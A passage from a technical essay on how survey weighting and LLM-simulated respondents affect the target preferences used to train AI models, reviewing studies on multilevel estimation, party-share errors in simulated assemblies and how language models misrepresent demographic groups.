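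Kim drew 200 random samples at each of five sizes (about 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people), estimated the usage rate in each cell, and compared the estimates with the full survey. Kim publicly registered the methods, measures and decision rule before the comparison, although a pilot with samples of 100 had already informed the predictions.

The simulated respondents had profiles from NVIDIA's Korean persona set. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's K-EXAONE each supplied about 8,000 sets of answers for 2024. The study compared ten methods:

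- the raw average in each cell
- raking
- a simple regression on age and sex
- a multilevel model
- a simpler kind of partial pooling without age or sex effects
- the previous survey alone
- the previous survey as a starting estimate that new data could revise
- simulated answers with a correction for bias
- simulated answers as a starting estimate
- the overall average of the human sample, as a minimum standard

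The study's targets were individual cells, so it did not need to average estimates across cells by population share. It therefore tests the multilevel regression in MRP but not the post-stratification.

When no cell was deliberately left out, the multilevel model had the lowest average error of any method that used only the new human sample. With 100 people, its error was 6.5 percentage points, and Kim estimated from a fitted curve that the raw averages would need about 384 people to match that. At 800 people, the raw averages still had an error of 4.7 points, compared with 3.0 for the multilevel model, although Kim had predicted that they would catch up between 200 and 400. Raking was no better than the raw averages, because it mainly corrects the balance between groups and the task was to estimate each group separately.

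With a human sample of 50, K-EXAONE's corrected answers were about as accurate as the multilevel model's estimates. K-EXAONE's answers improved much less than those estimates as the sample grew, and their error was still 6.8 points at 800 people. Reusing the previous year's survey gave an error of 3.7 points, lower than that of every method based only on a new sample of 200 or fewer. But that survey had 9,699 respondents, and when Kim cut it to the same size as the new sample, the multilevel model was more accurate at every size.

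### Prior, correction or covariate

In a harder test, Kim removed all the human respondents from one cell at a time and estimated that cell from the others. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Method for the missing cell | 50 people | 200 people | 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average of the human sample | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| Multilevel model, human answers only | 11.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
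| K-EXAONE's answers as a fixed prior | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| K-EXAONE's answers with a correction | 9.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| K-EXAONE's answers as a covariate | 10.3 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Gemini's answers as a covariate | 8.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

A *prior* is a starting estimate that data can revise. Let $p_{0j}$ be the simulated usage rate in a cell, and let $\kappa$ now stand for the number of human respondents that the prior is worth. If $y_j$ of the cell's $n_j$ human respondents use a service, the revised estimate is

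$$\frac{y_j + \kappa\,p_{0j}}{n_j + \kappa}$$

With no respondents in the cell, this equals $p_{0j}$ for any $\kappa$. The error stayed at 14.4 points even when the human sample grew from 50 to 800, because all the new people were in other cells. This was worse than giving the missing cell the overall human average. The multilevel model avoids this problem because it estimates a missing cell using effects learned from the other cells.

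For the *correction*, Kim measured the gap between simulated and human answers in the observed cells, fitted a straight line to the gap by age, and subtracted the predicted gap from the missing cell's simulated rate. This helped because the simulation was badly biased, but it can increase the error when the original data are good. On the previous year's survey, the same kind of correction raised the error from 3.7 to 5.6 points with 100 people and lowered it only with 800 people, to 3.3 points.

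Kim added the log-odds of each cell's simulated usage rate to the multilevel model as a *covariate*, a variable that helps a regression predict an answer, and let the human data determine its coefficient. If the coefficient is zero, the simulation has no effect on the estimates. With a larger coefficient, the model uses the simulated differences between cells, scaled to fit the observed cells. The simulation can therefore help even if all its rates are too high, as long as the pattern across cells is roughly right. This could also ease the difficulty that Buttice and Highton identified, since a simulation can supply a new predictor for every question.

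Kim added this method after seeing the registered results, so it needs testing on new data. The registered prediction was that simulated answers, used as a prior or with a correction, would beat partial pooling on missing cells. Of 40 comparisons, 10 favored the simulated answers, 22 favored pooling and 8 were inconclusive. A stronger multilevel model assumed that neighboring age groups were similar and let the effect of age differ by sex. With 50 people and no simulated data, it reduced the error from 11.1 to 9.9 points. Using Gemini's answers as a covariate still brought the error below 9.9 points, but using K-EXAONE's did not. Gemini's answers had done worse than K-EXAONE's with a correction, so a developer can't assume that the best simulation for one method will be the best for another.

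The choice of method also depends on whether the developer cares more about average error or the worst-estimated group. With the smallest samples, the fixed prior had a higher average error than the multilevel model, but its largest error in any missing cell was smaller, at 42.4 points compared with 49.5. Kim points out that this result depended on how wrong the simulation was.

### Nineteen-year-olds standing in for teenagers

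The youngest people in NVIDIA's Korean persona set are 19, but the survey's teenage band covers ages 10 to 19. All the simulated "teenagers" were therefore 19, compared with only 15.5 percent of the real ones. K-EXAONE's simulated rates differed by an average of 7.5 points from those of real 19-year-olds, 11.8 points from those of the whole teenage band, and 12.9 points from those of people aged 18 and under. The first figure is uncertain because the survey had only 75 people aged 19, but we would expect the differences to fall in this order if the missing ages caused much of the error.

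Giving the simulated 19-year-olds more weight would correct the teenage cell's share of the population, but the cell would still include no one aged 12. A developer could define the youngest cell as 19-year-olds only, or find another source for younger people. A developer can easily find the mismatch in advance by comparing the ages in the persona set with those in the constituency. Kim and a co-author had already reported it in an earlier study of the same simulated answers, but Kim overlooked it in the registered plan for this comparison.

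### Intervals that are too narrow

Kim also checked the models' *95 percent intervals*, ranges that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. None of the three methods with reported intervals reached that level. With no cell removed, the multilevel model's intervals contained the full survey's figure 85.8 percent of the time with 50 people and 81.9 percent with 800. More data made the intervals narrower, but the errors caused by the model's assumptions didn't shrink at the same rate. Part of the shortfall may also be because Kim fitted the model to unweighted answers but judged it against weighted rates.

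The intervals were least reliable for services that almost everyone or almost nobody in a cell used. When Gemini's answers served as a fixed prior for a missing cell, the intervals contained the true figure only 53 to 56 percent of the time. Adding simulated answers as a covariate improved the estimates but left the intervals too narrow. A developer who used these intervals to judge whether a majority was secure would be overconfident.

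### From media use to values

Kim measured people's use of services rather than their values. Media habits often vary strongly with age, which gives a multilevel model a clear pattern to fit. Opinions may vary less between groups. In Buttice and Highton's data, differences between states accounted for only about 0.9 percent of the variation in opinion on the average question outside the cultural topics. When cells differ that little, partial pooling moves a small cell's estimate almost all the way to the average, and a covariate has less variation to explain. The finding that 100 people can match 384 therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold in general.

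The fixed prior's failure carries over, because it follows from the formula and applies to any yes-or-no question. The problem of people missing from the persona set carries over too. The covariate is promising for values but uncertain. Wang's small models reproduced only about a quarter of the real differences between countries, and a coefficient could in principle scale these differences back up to their true size. But Kim's settings strongly discouraged coefficients much above 1, to limit the harm from a misleading simulation, so a developer would have to reconsider that choice. Kim also removed only one cell at a time, which left people of the same age but the other sex in the sample. A missing country or religious minority may have no such close match.

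The human sample could also become expensive. A hundred people answering all 12,746 pairs would give nearly 1.3 million answers. A developer would more likely ask them about a small selection of pairs and assume that the simulation makes similar errors on the rest. Kim's results can't support that assumption, because Kim's human sample answered questions about every service compared.

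## How far do the weights move the target utility?

A better estimate for a small cell affects the trained model only if it changes the vote shares. The size of that change depends on how closely the weights follow people's preferences and how much the groups' shares change. Whether it reverses a ranking also depends on how close the vote was.

### Weights that are unrelated to preferences

Let $v_i$ be 1 if respondent $i$ prefers $x$ to $y$ and 0 otherwise, let $w_i$ be the respondent's weight, and let a bar mark an average over respondents. The weighted vote share is the average of $w_i v_i$ divided by the average weight. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

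$$\frac{\overline{wv}}{\bar w} = \frac{\bar w\,\bar v + \mathrm{Cov}(w,v)}{\bar w} = \bar v + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,v)}{\bar w}$$

Weighting therefore changes the vote share by $\mathrm{Cov}(w,v)/\bar w$. If people with large weights are as likely as others to prefer $x$, the covariance is zero and the vote share stays the same, however uneven the weights are. For example, doubling the weight of everyone born on a Tuesday would make the result noisier but wouldn't favor either outcome.

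In terms of Kish's design effect $D$, the same change is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,v)}{\bar w} = r\, s_v \sqrt{D-1}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between weights and votes, and $s_v$ is the standard deviation of the votes, which is at most 0.5. In the earlier raking example, $D$ was 1.06 and the vote share rose from 0.42 to 0.46, which implies a correlation of about 0.34. Even with a perfect correlation, those weights couldn't have changed the vote share on any question by more than about 12 percentage points.

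The correlation between the weights and people's answers differs from question to question, so the same weights can shift a vote on a carbon tax by several points but leave the choice between a kayak and a horse unchanged.

### A limit from the groups' shares

A developer who knows only the groups' shares can still limit the change. Suppose new weights change cell $c$'s share of the total from $P_c$ to $Q_c$, and let $p_c$ be the vote share within the cell. The overall vote share changes by $\sum_c (Q_c - P_c)\,p_c$. The cells that gain weight gain a total equal to the total variation distance (TVD), and the other cells lose the same total. The change is therefore the distance times the difference between the average vote share where weight was added and the average where it was removed. That difference can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest cells:

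$$|\Delta p| \le \mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)\,(p_{\max} - p_{\min})$$

In the raking example, this lowers the upper limit on the error before weighting from 15 points to 9. The actual error is 6 points. NVIDIA's Korean profiles differed from the April 2026 register by 0.0181, so their limit is about half a point on any question where the cells differ by no more than 30 points.

The limit on how far the weights can move the target utility depends on the simulated vote shares. If the model understates the differences between groups, the weights will appear to have little effect, as happened with the simulated countries.

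### From vote shares to utilities

If the square root in the Thurstonian formula equals 1, the utility gap between two outcomes is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Its slope is $1/\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. At an even split ($p = 0.5$), the slope is $\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2.5, so a change of one percentage point in $p$ moves the gap by about 0.025.

| Vote share for $x$ | Utility gap | Effect of one more percentage point |
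|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.025 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.032 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.059 |
| 98% | 2.05 | 0.273 |

The same change in vote share moves the utilities more when the vote is lopsided, but a small change can reverse their order only when the vote is nearly tied.

The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured range from roughly −3 to 3. If 373 outcomes were spread evenly over that range, adjacent outcomes would be 0.016 apart, so a rise of 0.025 would move an outcome past one or two others. A small error in the weights can therefore reorder outcomes of nearly equal utility, but it won't move one from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

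### A worked reversal

In a hypothetical population of only Democrats and Republicans, 70 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans prefer $x$ to $y$.

| Democrats' share of the weight | Vote share for $x$ | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.560 | +0.151 |
| 50% | 0.525 | +0.063 |
| 42.9% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.490 | −0.025 |
| 30% | 0.455 | −0.113 |

With equal shares $x$ wins, and with a 40/60 split $y$ wins. The order changes where the Democrats' share equals

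$$d^* = \frac{0.5 - p_R}{p_D - p_R} = \frac{0.15}{0.35} \approx 0.429$$

where $p_D$ and $p_R$ are the two parties' vote shares. This value lies between 0 and 1 only if the parties favor different outcomes. When both parties favor the same one, no choice of party weights can reverse the result.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between hypothetical plans for regulating AI. Across the whole sample, people favored, by 12 percentage points, plans that put safety ahead of innovation. Changing the countries' weights would not reverse this result, because the estimate pointed the same way in every country, although it was not statistically significant in China.

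People also preferred international to national regulation, but by only about a quarter as much. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. A developer who polled only China would train a model towards the opposite answer. The margin is small and the seven samples were nearly equal in size, so the country weights discussed earlier could also matter.

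### The coin toss for party

Mazeika and colleagues report runs of the simulated assembly only with an even split between the parties, so the following figures are calculations from the invented vote shares above, not experimental results.

The coin toss leaves out independents. In its standard question, the polling company Gallup asks people whether they are Republican, Democrat or independent, then asks independents which party they lean towards (*Quarterly Party Affiliation*, 2025). In 2025 a record 45 percent of US adults called themselves independents (Jones 2026, *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*).

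Suppose the other 55 percent are split evenly between the parties, and a share $q$ of independents prefer $x$. The vote share is then

$$p = 0.55 \times 0.525 + 0.45\,q$$

and $y$ wins if $q$ is below about 0.47. With $q$ at 0.45, the total is 0.491. The coin toss would give the wrong winner even though the two parties really were equal in size.

A developer could instead count independents with the party they lean towards. The result would then depend on the balance between the parties, which has shifted recently. Drudge Retort's *More Americans Are Identifying as Democrats Ahead of Midterms* (2026) repeats a New York Times summary of Gallup data, in which Democrats and independents who lean Democratic had their largest advantage over Republicans since 2008. If that advantage were 10 points, a split of 55 to 45, the vote share for $x$ would be 0.543 instead of 0.525. The coin toss would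 understate the share by less than 2 points, so ignoring the Democratic lead would make little difference in this example.

Treating independents as party members could move the target utility more. In a Pew Research Center survey of 9,750 adults, described in *Why Americans Identify as Republicans and Democrats* (Shepard, 2026), independents who leaned towards a party were motivated more by opposition to the other party's policies than by support for their own side's. Their answers may differ from those of committed members, so a simulated leaner would need a different prompt, particularly as Republicans in the assembly are prompted not to be moderate.

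The coin toss conflicts with the team's description of the assembly as demographically representative. It could be defended as a deliberate rule that neither party should dominate, which is a coherent choice of constituency, much like giving every country equal weight. The rule also protects the target from shifts in party identification, which can change much faster than age or education. But the team would still have to justify excluding independents.

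The coin toss also makes party independent of race, age and state. In the example, a state where 70 percent of people are Republicans has a true vote share of 0.455, but the assembly would give 0.525. A state where 70 percent are Democrats has a true share of 0.595, and the assembly would again give 0.525. These 7-point errors cancel if the two states have equal weight, so the national total can be correct even when every state has a large error. Reweighting the states can't fix these errors either, because the simulated vote share is the same in both states and the covariance between the state weights and the votes is therefore zero.

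The national total can also be wrong when party matters more in some groups than in others. Suppose 14 percent of adults belong to a group that is 85 percent Democratic, while the whole population is evenly split. Within the group, 65 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans prefer $x$. Outside it, the figures are 70 and 30 percent. The true vote share for $x$ is 0.499. Assigning each person's party by coin toss raises it to 0.514, so $x$ wins instead of $y$.

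Few of the assembly's questions are likely to reverse in this way, because most were not close and many had nothing to do with politics. The close, partisan questions are at risk, and a claim to have reduced political bias matters most for those.

### Random noise and wrong weights

When opinion is evenly divided, the standard error of a vote share based on the assembly's six votes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{6}} \approx 0.204$$

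or about 20 percentage points. This makes an error of 2 or 3 points in the weights look trivial.

However, much of the noise averages out, because the fitting program estimates each utility from all the questions that include the outcome. Each outcome appears in about 68 of the 12,746 questions and collects about 410 votes, of which about 328 are in the training questions. If the votes are independent, the standard error of an outcome's average vote share is at most about 2.5 percentage points over all the questions, or 2.8 over the training questions. Training can also average out noise, since the team trained the small model for only two passes through the data, which gave it little chance to memorize each panel's accidental result.

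A wrong weight shifts the result of every question that divides the groups towards the overweighted group's view, so collecting more votes doesn't remove the error. Suppose the Democrats' share is wrong by 10 points, the Republicans' share is wrong by the same amount in the other direction, and the parties differ by 35 points on a set of questions. The average result on those questions is then off by 3.5 points.

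| Votes per outcome | Standard error from chance | Error from the wrong party share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 410 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 4,100 | 0.8 points | 3.5 points |

Beyond about 200 votes per outcome, the party error is larger than the standard error, so a developer with the assembly's budget would gain more from correcting the party shares than from collecting more votes.

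Putting exactly three Democrats and three Republicans on every panel would do little to solve either problem. Choosing each member's party by coin toss produces that split only 31 percent of the time, but guaranteeing it would reduce the standard error in the worked example only slightly, from 20.4 to 19.1 points, because most of the variation is between people of the same party. An even panel also wouldn't help if the real population weren't evenly split.

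The assembly's test questions can't reveal a wrong party share, because the panels that answered them used the same coin toss.

### The population matters more than the method

A survey of AI users gives an idea of how large these effects are with real answers. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 US adults who used AI assistants. She estimated the makeup of the AI-using population by combining census records with each group's rate of AI use, then compared several sets of weights. The last column in the table averages the change from the default over four estimates: the shares of people whose main assistant is ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and the share worried about how companies use their data.

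| Weights | Design effect | Mainly use ChatGPT | Mainly use Gemini | Average change from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.6% | 24.6% | 0.6 points |
| AI users, by age and education (default) | 1.13 | 58.2% | 25.4% | – |
| AI users, adding industry | 1.54 | 58.0% | 25.2% | 0.7 points |
| AI users, adding inferred income and employment | 2.24 | 55.5% | 27.3% | 1.6 points |
| All US adults | 3.20 | 52.0% | 30.5% | 3.6 points |

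Changing the weighting variables moved the estimates by about 1 or 2 points, while changing the population from AI users to all adults moved them by 3.6 points. Gemini gained from the change in population partly because its users are on average about four years older than ChatGPT's, and AI users are younger than other adults. Worry about data use fell only from 80.4 to 78.3 percent when the population changed.

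Compared with no weighting, the default weights lowered ChatGPT's share by 1.4 points and the weights for all adults lowered it by 7.6 points. If the design effects are Kish's, the covariance formula gives a weak correlation between weight and choosing ChatGPT in both cases, about −0.08 and −0.10. The weights for all adults lowered the share more mainly because they varied about four times as much as the default weights.

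ChatGPT stayed well ahead of Gemini under every weighting scheme. The estimate for all adults is unreliable because its effective sample size is only about 620 and it gives extra weight to the few older users in the sample, where just 72 respondents were 65 or over. Those users can't represent older people who don't use AI. Zou rejects the all-adult weights because her study is about users. A developer who gives all adults standing would have to interview non-users as well.

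### Early tests with human raters

Researchers were studying how the choice of judges affects AI systems before simulated assemblies existed. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a system to decide whether online comments were toxic. It predicted how each person in a large pool of raters would judge a comment, and let the user choose the makeup of a 12-person jury by race, gender and political affiliation. The team asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analyzed 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times the share in the original pool, which was 74 percent White.

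The chosen juries changed 14 percent of a standard system's classifications, but this figure probably overstates the effect of the jury's makeup. The standard system predicted a single judgment for each comment and was less accurate at predicting individual raters, so some of the changes may come from the jury model's greater accuracy.

Gordon and colleagues also developed a way to find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision, which would be useful for a simulated assembly. In the party example, a jury of six Democrats and six Republicans gives $x$ an expected vote share of 52.5 percent. Replacing one Democrat with a Republican lowers it to 49.6 percent, so the result depends on a single seat. A developer could publish how small a change would reverse the result on each politically important question, so that readers could see which results depend on disputed weights.

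*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) tested whether different people prefer different language models. Participants discussed topics of their choice with 21 models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. The ranking changed with the participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the United States, and the small open model Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of this movement could be noise, since random samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models.

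PRISM also tested how much the wider population would like a model chosen for everybody by a small group. Larger random groups usually chose better. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the US data, the population as a whole slightly preferred the models chosen by groups of 100 White participants to those chosen by representative groups, but non-White people were worse off. No choice satisfied everyone, because even the most popular model was people's first choice in at most 45 percent of the comparisons that included it.

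### Newer tests on trained models

PRISM's participants chose among finished models, whereas a target utility affects a model through training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained seven models on different groups' ratings, using equal numbers from each group in the comparisons. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings improved by 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between White and Black raters on the same measure was 4.7 points, and the difference between women and men on toxicity was 3.4 points.

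These differences come from replacing one group entirely with the other. If the effect is proportional, changing the liberals' share by 10 points would move the result by only half a point. The team found larger effects from technical choices. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on only the majority's rating. This supports using vote shares instead of majorities, but all the conversations were about gender, so the result may not carry over to other topics.

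Sana and colleagues tested a more realistic correction. Their weighted model's lead over the unweighted one corresponds to a utility gap of only 0.05, compared with 0.30 for the panel model's lead. Demographics may not account for all of the weighted model's small advantage, because the weighting also adjusted for how many comparisons each rater had supplied, while the unweighted model gave more influence to people who had supplied more. A third model, trained on 230 raters marked in PRISM as representative of the United States, ranked between the panel model and the weighted one.

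*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how party shares affect a model's answers. They trained two copies of each of three models on synthetic feedback. One copy's feedback came from an audience of 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other's came from an audience with those shares reversed. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differed widely. On average over five runs, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B differed on 41 percent of the questions, the copies of Mistral-7B on 12 percent, and the copies of GPT-OSS-20B on 21 percent. In every run, the copy trained mainly on Democrats' feedback gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average.

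The design made the effect as large as possible. Every synthetic Democrat preferred the available answer most popular among real Democrats, and every synthetic Republican preferred the one most popular among real Republicans. When the two favorites differed, all the Democrats and none of the Republicans supported the Democratic favorite, so moving from 90 to 10 percent Democrats changed its vote share by 80 points, the most that the earlier limit allows. In the simulated assembly, individuals can disagree with their party, and the error in the party shares is probably much smaller.

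In a further experiment with an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the team varied the size of the difference by replacing part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population. The mixture determines the values in the middle column.

| Feedback from the general population | Difference in the Democrats' share | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 points | 31.9% |
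| 25% | 60 points | 21.3% |
| 50% | 40 points | 16.9% |
| 75% | 20 points | 10.0% |
| 100% | 0 points | 3.8% |

The last row shows how much the two copies differed through chance alone. Above that level, each percentage point of difference in the party shares changed the answers to about a third of a percent of the questions. At that rate, a 5-point error would change fewer than 2 percent of the answers, even though the team had chosen questions that divide the parties. This estimate is rough because the team ran each mixture only once.

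With the 90/10 audiences, more feedback made the copies disagree more, as expected from the calculation about noise and bias. They disagreed on 20.6 percent of questions when 10 synthetic users judged each training question, 26.9 percent with 20 users, and 32.9 percent with 50. Each copy learned its unbalanced audience's preferences more thoroughly when it was trained on more of that audience's answers.

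Even when the team removed all the training questions about one area of politics, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B disagreed on about 40 percent of the questions in that area. The other two models changed less consistently. A developer therefore can't assume that an error in the party shares will affect only the topics in the training questions. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B disagreed on only 3.1 percent of questions, even though they had the same opposite audiences.

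## Can weighting correct simulated respondents who answer unlike real people?

A developer can get the party shares exactly right and still train a model towards the wrong target, if simulated Republicans don't answer as real Republicans do. The error formula from the start, in which hats mark the values that a project actually uses, keeps these problems apart:

$$\hat p - p = \underbrace{\sum_j (\hat w_j - w_j)\,p_j}_{\text{composition error}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \hat w_j\,(\hat p_j - p_j)}_{\text{response error}}$$

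*Composition error* comes from giving groups the wrong shares of the population, and *response error* comes from simulated members of a group answering unlike its real members. Correct weights eliminate composition error but not response error.

| | Share of population | Share of sample | Real share preferring $x$ | Simulated share preferring $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 50% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
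| Old | 50% | 70% | 40% | 65% |

The real vote share for $x$ is 50 percent, and the unweighted simulation gives 68 percent. The composition error is −4 points and the response error is 22 points. Correcting the weights raises the simulated share to 70 percent and the total error from 18 points to 20, because the excess weight on old people had offset part of the response error. Other weights wouldn't help much either, because a weighted average can't fall below its lowest value, and both groups' simulated shares are at least 65 percent.

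Real simulations can fail in this way. In a study by Jang and colleagues, 68 percent of real Koreans chose the first option on a question about environmental priorities. Among simulated respondents, 90 percent chose it when the prompt gave a full profile, and 100 percent chose it when the prompt said only that the respondent was a Korean citizen.

Correct weights can even push the total in the wrong direction. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between demographic groups. The simulation matched the direction of the real difference in 49 and reversed it in 51, and the rest were ties. On a question about how to protect the environment, 53 percent of real people aged 60 and over chose the first option, compared with 49 percent of those aged 19 to 29. Among the simulated respondents, the oldest group had the lowest share, at 32 percent. Moving weight from the younger group to the older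 one would therefore lower the simulated total but raise the real one.

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) comes close to isolating response error. It gave each simulated respondent the profile of one of 2,414 real participants in the World Values Survey, so the simulated sample had the same makeup as the human one. The distribution of simulated answers still didn't match that of the real ones.

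### Black Republicans who answer as Republicans

One wave of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a large survey of US adults, contains only about thirty Black Republicans. A simulation can easily produce a thousand. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested whether a model given both traits uses both.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos took the questions from 15 waves of the panel between 2017 and 2021 and asked eight models to divide 1,000 imaginary people among the possible answers. The people shared one, two or three traits, drawn from age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. This produced 21 million simulated distributions, which they compared with the answers of every real group of at least 20 respondents.

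The test uses a model's errors to infer which demographic traits it relies on. A model makes characteristic errors when it simulates Black people and different ones when it simulates Republicans. When it simulates Black Republicans, its error should resemble the sum of the two if it uses both traits, or the error for Republicans alone if it ignores race. Across the eight models, the error for a single trait, whichever of the two matched better, explained the combined group's error better than the sum did in 75 to 82 percent of cases.

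Those percentages need a baseline, because noise favors the better of two candidates. Rennard and Xypolopoulos built artificial cases for GPT-4o-mini and found that the single trait would win 40 percent of the time if the traits were added perfectly, and 84 percent if one trait were dropped completely. GPT-4o-mini's actual figure was 78 percent, much closer to the result for dropping a trait. On a smaller set of questions, the figures for two newer models were 79 percent for GPT-5.5 and 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Asking GPT-4o-mini to combine the traits or to reason step by step made almost no difference.

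The models kept the more important trait only slightly more often than chance. Compared with how often each trait mattered more in the human data, they kept race 9.5 percentage points less often, religion 5 points less often, and gender 12.5 points more often. GPT-4o-mini mostly dropped minority identities, such as Black, Hispanic, Jewish or atheist, but kept "White" more often than the human data justified.

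This limits what demographic weights can do. Suppose a model answers only according to party, so that the simulated share for race $r$ and party $b$ is $\hat p_b$ whatever the race. The total is then

$$\sum_{r,b} w_{rb}\,\hat p_b = \sum_b \Big(\sum_r w_{rb}\Big)\,\hat p_b$$

and only the party totals affect it. If Black adults are 14 percent of a population but 7 percent of the profiles, and their support for $x$ is 20 points higher than other people's within each party, correcting their share should raise the total by 1.4 points. With the party shares held fixed, the simulated total wouldn't change at all. Giving Black Republicans their correct share would merely add a few more Republicans. Real models are less extreme, since they sometimes keep race and drop party, but the correction would still lose much of its effect.

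Among real people, the effects of two traits are nearly additive. For example, being Black shifts opinion by about the same amount among Republicans as among Democrats. Interactions like the one that made raking miss by 2 points in the city and country example are therefore usually small, at least on these American questions. Matching each trait's totals separately should often be good enough when real people supply the answers.

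### Errors that begin with one trait

Teaching a model to combine traits wouldn't be enough to make it accurate, because most of the error is already present when a profile has only one trait, such as "Republican" or "Black". For profiles with two traits, GPT-4o-mini's answers had an average total variation distance of 0.238 from the real ones. Adding together the model's own single-trait answers gave a slightly worse distance of 0.247, while adding together the real single-trait answers gave 0.062.

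The models also got the size of some single-trait differences wrong. The average distance between a party's supporters and the whole population was 0.071 in the human data and 0.130 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation. For race it was 0.080 in both. Simulation can therefore exaggerate the differences between American parties, even though it understated the differences between countries in Wang's experiment. A mistake in the party shares could then move the simulated total nearly twice as far as it would move the real one.

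Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that "digital twins", simulations of particular real people, estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Its companion page, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups. If a sample has too few Republicans, the usual remedy is to give them more weight, but this increases the influence of a group that the model simulates badly.

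Better models should reduce the response error. GPT-5.5's error was 34 to 38 percent lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, although it dropped traits just as often. Some of the remaining error may reflect changes in public opinion since 2017–2021, because the prompts didn't specify which year to simulate.

### When equal weights fit better

If a model simulates large groups least accurately, the wrong weights could give a more accurate total than the right ones. Wu and colleagues at Amazon found a pattern like this. For each question and country, their method divides the population into groups by age and gender, plus whichever of education, religion and ethnicity a language model selects as relevant. A model then writes several points of view for each group and estimates how a person with each view would answer.

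The team combined the groups in three ways: by estimated population share, equally, and with "inverse" weights intended to favor small groups. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance from real answers on GlobalOpinionQA. This distance is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Model | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
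| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights came closest to the human answers with every model, but never by more than 3 percent. The inverse weights add little evidence because they are nearly equal too. Each group's inverse weight is proportional to $1 - w$, where $w$ is its population weight. With 32 groups, about the average number here, a group with a tenth of the population gets 2.9 percent of the total inverse weight, and a group with a thousandth gets 3.2 percent.

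Wu and colleagues suggest that equal weights did better because larger groups had larger errors. Their evidence for this is weak. On GlobalOpinionQA, the rank correlation between a group's weight and its error was −0.006 in rich countries, 0.010 in middle-income ones and 0.059 in poor ones, where zero means no relationship. It reached 0.137 on a subset of questions about health and the environment. They also measured each group's error against the whole country's answers rather than the group's own, so a perfect simulation of a minority with unusual views would be scored as having a large error.

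The population weights are approximate. The team multiplied separate totals together, as if religion, education and age were unrelated, and then had a language model remove implausible combinations. As the earlier example of retired people showed, this can badly misstate a group's size. The experiment therefore compares equal weights with rough estimates of population shares, and accurate shares might have done better or worse. Equal weighting may also help by mixing more varied answers, which would bring the combined result closer to the views of a divided public.

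Even a large improvement in fit wouldn't make equal weights fair. For one Belgian question, the method kept 29 groups, and the largest had about 750 times the population weight of the smallest. Counting the groups equally raises the share of people aged 65 and over from 24 to 45 percent, and the share of Muslims from 2.5 to 14 percent. Dividing Christians into Catholics and Protestants would create more Christian groups and give Christians more influence, even though the population would be the same. A developer who wants every Belgian to count equally has no reason to accept these shares. Wu and colleagues agree that equal weighting isn't a universal rule of fairness.

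How the model generated the answers mattered far more than the weights. On the part of the dataset with individual survey records, writing several points of view per group instead of one lowered Qwen2.5-7B's distance from 0.314 to 0.211, about 15 times the improvement from equal weights.

### One answer or a probability

The way a prompt asks for an answer can also cause response error. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes an experiment by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online surveys and so has a commercial interest in the result. Prolific surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer products, had an AI moderator interview them, and tried to reproduce their answers with simulated respondents.

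Simulating the 996 people from their demographic profiles gave about three times the error of asking the model once for the overall distribution, without profiles. Andrew Gordon, the study's first author, explained that the simulated people converged on stereotyped answers. Adding interview transcripts halved the loss of variety, but the results were still worse than the model's single estimate of the overall distribution.

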